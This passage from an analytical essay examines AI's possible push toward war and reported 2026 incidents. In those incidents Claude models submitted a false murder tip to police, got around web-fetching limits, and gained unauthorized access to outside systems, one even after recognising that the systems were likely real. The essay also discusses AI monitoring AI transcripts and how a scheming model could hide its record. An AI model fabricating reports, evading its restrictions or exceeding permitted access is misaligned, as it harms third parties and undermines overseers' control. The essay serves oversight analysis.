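| 0.1 points | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 point | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5 points | 23% | 64% | 92% |

The calculation assumes that the pushes act independently and all in the same direction. They are probably not independent if many governments or commands use the same few models, since one fault could then affect several crises at once. The average number of added wars would stay at 0.2, but the wars would be more likely to come in clusters.

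The assumption that AI makes war more likely is more open to challenge, because AI could also prevent wars by spotting a false alarm or finding a compromise that tired officials had missed. If it raised the risk by a percentage point in some crises and lowered it by a point in equally many others, the expected number of wars would not change. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The estimate should also count only the risk that remains after human checks, such as the one by the officials who stopped the boarding in 2026. If checks catch nine false reports in ten, errors that would have added ten percentage points to the risk add only one.

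This would be very hard to detect from experience. Suppose the usual risk is 5% per crisis and AI raises it to 6%. By the same test used for the opioid prescriptions, the increase would reach twice the standard deviation expected from chance only after about 1,900 crises. There will never be that many comparable international crises, so investigators would have to look for the pushes directly, by tracing false reports like the one about the Chinese ship to their sources.

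## Claude's unintended actions on real websites

An AI system's influence is much easier to trace if somebody has kept a record of what the system did. Anthropic stores records of its tests, and in October 2026 it disclosed that Claude had taken actions on real websites that its staff had not intended. The incidents did little harm, but unlike most of the earlier cases, they involved modern AI systems acting without a person approving each step.

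### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four kinds. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required payment or special access, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

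Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organizations and left out some details of each case, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the account, including the finding that the actions had "minimal real-world impact".

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. By this it means that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. This is hard to place in the division between error, sabotage and intent, because people chose the goal but not the means. A persistent system can get past a safeguard without a hidden aim, simply because the safeguard blocks its task.

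Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). That is close to an admission that the monitoring had not been reliable enough.

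### A false tip about a murder

The clearest case began late on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Claude filled in a form for tips about a killer, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area. It had seen nobody, and the page didn't describe the killer.

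A false witness statement in a murder case is arguably destructive, but the instruction left the model to decide what counted as destructive. A ban on submitting any form would have been clearer, and software that blocked submissions would have worked even if the model had ignored the ban.

The police website recorded the tip but marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. The tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) traces these dates to the police statement.

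The police then found the submission in their own records. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune quoted them as saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. The nine-day delay may be harder to excuse than the 72-day one because Anthropic already knew about the tip, although it may have been checking for other cases.

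### Missed by the sender, stopped by the recipient

The case counts against the premise that people notice interference. Anthropic set the task, ran the model and stored a record of what it wrote, but took ten weeks to discover the false tip. The police had a record too. Neither organization had a reason to look for a false tip from an AI system, so no one connected the records to Claude during that time.

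It also supports the sceptic, because a routine filter stopped the tip before it had any effect, without anyone having to recognise that an AI system was involved. The filter was more independent of Anthropic's monitoring than most of the checks in earlier cases were of each other, because a different organization used it for a different purpose.

But one success is very little evidence of how well the filter works. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is consistent with a filter that catches only 5% of such tips. It is also unclear why the system marked this tip as spam. The system probably did not assess whether the tip was true, and a filter like this may discard honest tips too.

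The filter also removed a chance to discover where the tip came from. A detective who read the tip might have tried to contact the witness and become suspicious. But a public tip line presumably gets many useless messages, and the detective could easily have blamed an unreliable member of the public, as people at Natanz and the cancer clinics settled on ordinary explanations. This tip was so vague that it would probably have wasted a few hours at most, but one that named an innocent person could have done real harm.

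### Searching 481 million transcripts

A sceptic can reply that the tip was still discovered, because Anthropic had kept a record it could search later. The physicist at Tyler who traced the Therac-25's fault had to rely instead on an operator's memory of what she had typed. Stored records let investigators examine an AI system's actions long after everyone has forgotten the test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published the month before, describes how the company searched such records for more serious behaviour. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic considers these incidents significantly more severe than the actions it disclosed in October.

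Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

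Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Reading the flagged transcripts alone, at one a minute, would take a person about 77 working years, so a search on this scale is hardly possible without AI. But using Claude to look for Claude's misbehaviour weakens the check. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. If Claude misses a problem with an action while performing it, it may also miss the problem when reviewing the transcript.

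The search of 481 million transcripts also did not lead anyone to report the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic published the search results on 9 September, 19 days before it found the tip. The transcripts may not have included that test, or the search may have passed over the tip because Anthropic was looking for something worse.

All four cybersecurity incidents also had a common cause. The same outside partner had built the tests, in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet, so the safeguard that should have kept a simulated attack harmless was missing each time. Running more tests from the same partner would only have repeated the exposure.

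The false description of the tests does not fully explain what the models did. Anthropic edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, even though it recognised that real harm was now more likely.

### Normalization of deviance

An organization that finds one harmless incident after another may gradually stop worrying about them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this *normalization of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose crew of seven died when it broke apart in 1986. People depart from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions the departure seems normal.

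Before the disaster, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Engineers documented the damage, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually the burden of proof shifted from those who wanted to fly to those who urged caution. The night before the accident, engineers warned that the seals could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. Vaughan argued that these managers were competent people who sincerely believed the launch was safe.

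The shuttle's run of successful flights was misleading. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer one in 100. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely. This was almost certain to happen if the managers were right, but there was still a 79% chance of it if the engineers were right, so the record was weak evidence for either estimate over the other. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

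*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI companies. It identifies four mechanisms in the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and argues that all four are at work in AI development.

| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | AI development |
|---|---|---|
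| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times | Companies and countries compete to be first |
| False assurance from prior success | Shuttles kept returning despite damaged seals | A release without incident seems to validate both the model and its tests |
| Structural secrecy, in which an organization's own divisions block information | At Three Mile Island, warnings did not reach people who could act on them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
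| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the US regulator | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

Normalization matters for the friction argument because it can weaken many checks at once. Friction can also add to normalization, because whenever an outside filter stops an AI system's mistake, the developer sees another harmless incident, which may make the next one seem less alarming.

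But Barkett and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often the drift leads to disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare. A sceptic could find this reassuring, because most drift this common presumably does not end in catastrophe.

They acknowledge having no "smoking gun" for AI companies. The departures of safety researchers and the revisions to company safety policies fit normalization, but they also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether companies change their rules in response to new safety information, which would suggest learning, or loosen them when competitors move, which would suggest drift.

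So far, Anthropic's response to its incidents looks more like learning. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training and cybersecurity evaluations after the earlier incidents. Anthropic also published the October cases, which invited criticism it could have delayed by keeping quiet.

One small concern is that the October disclosure describes the new cases partly by comparing them with worse ones. The comparison may well be accurate, but a company that judges each incident against its last serious one can start calling more serious incidents minor without anybody saying anything false. A better indication will come when Anthropic restores live internet access. Anthropic set the condition for this itself, and if it alone decides whether its monitoring is good enough, outsiders will find it hard to tell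 whether it restored access because the monitoring improved or because the restriction became inconvenient.

### A minor event as evidence about catastrophe

The false tip is weak evidence for either side of the argument. Nothing suggests that Claude meant to harm the investigation or hide what it had done. Anthropic also found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents in the cybersecurity incidents. These cases therefore test how well people find actions that a model hasn't tried to hide. If a system with its own aims knew that its developers searched for misbehaviour, it might leave a much less useful record.

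The ten-week delay may also be a poor guide to how quickly Anthropic would notice something dangerous, since a company has more reason to watch for attacks than for web forms. But the January incident was an actual intrusion into another organization's system, and it took longer to find than the tip did. A delay of months would matter far more if the harm were sudden than it did for a vague tip in an old murder case.

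The police filter is an equally poor guide to how a military headquarters would respond. A tip line receives messages from strangers, and its staff expect many to be worthless. But the false report about the Chinese ship came from a colleague, in a format that officers were used to trusting.
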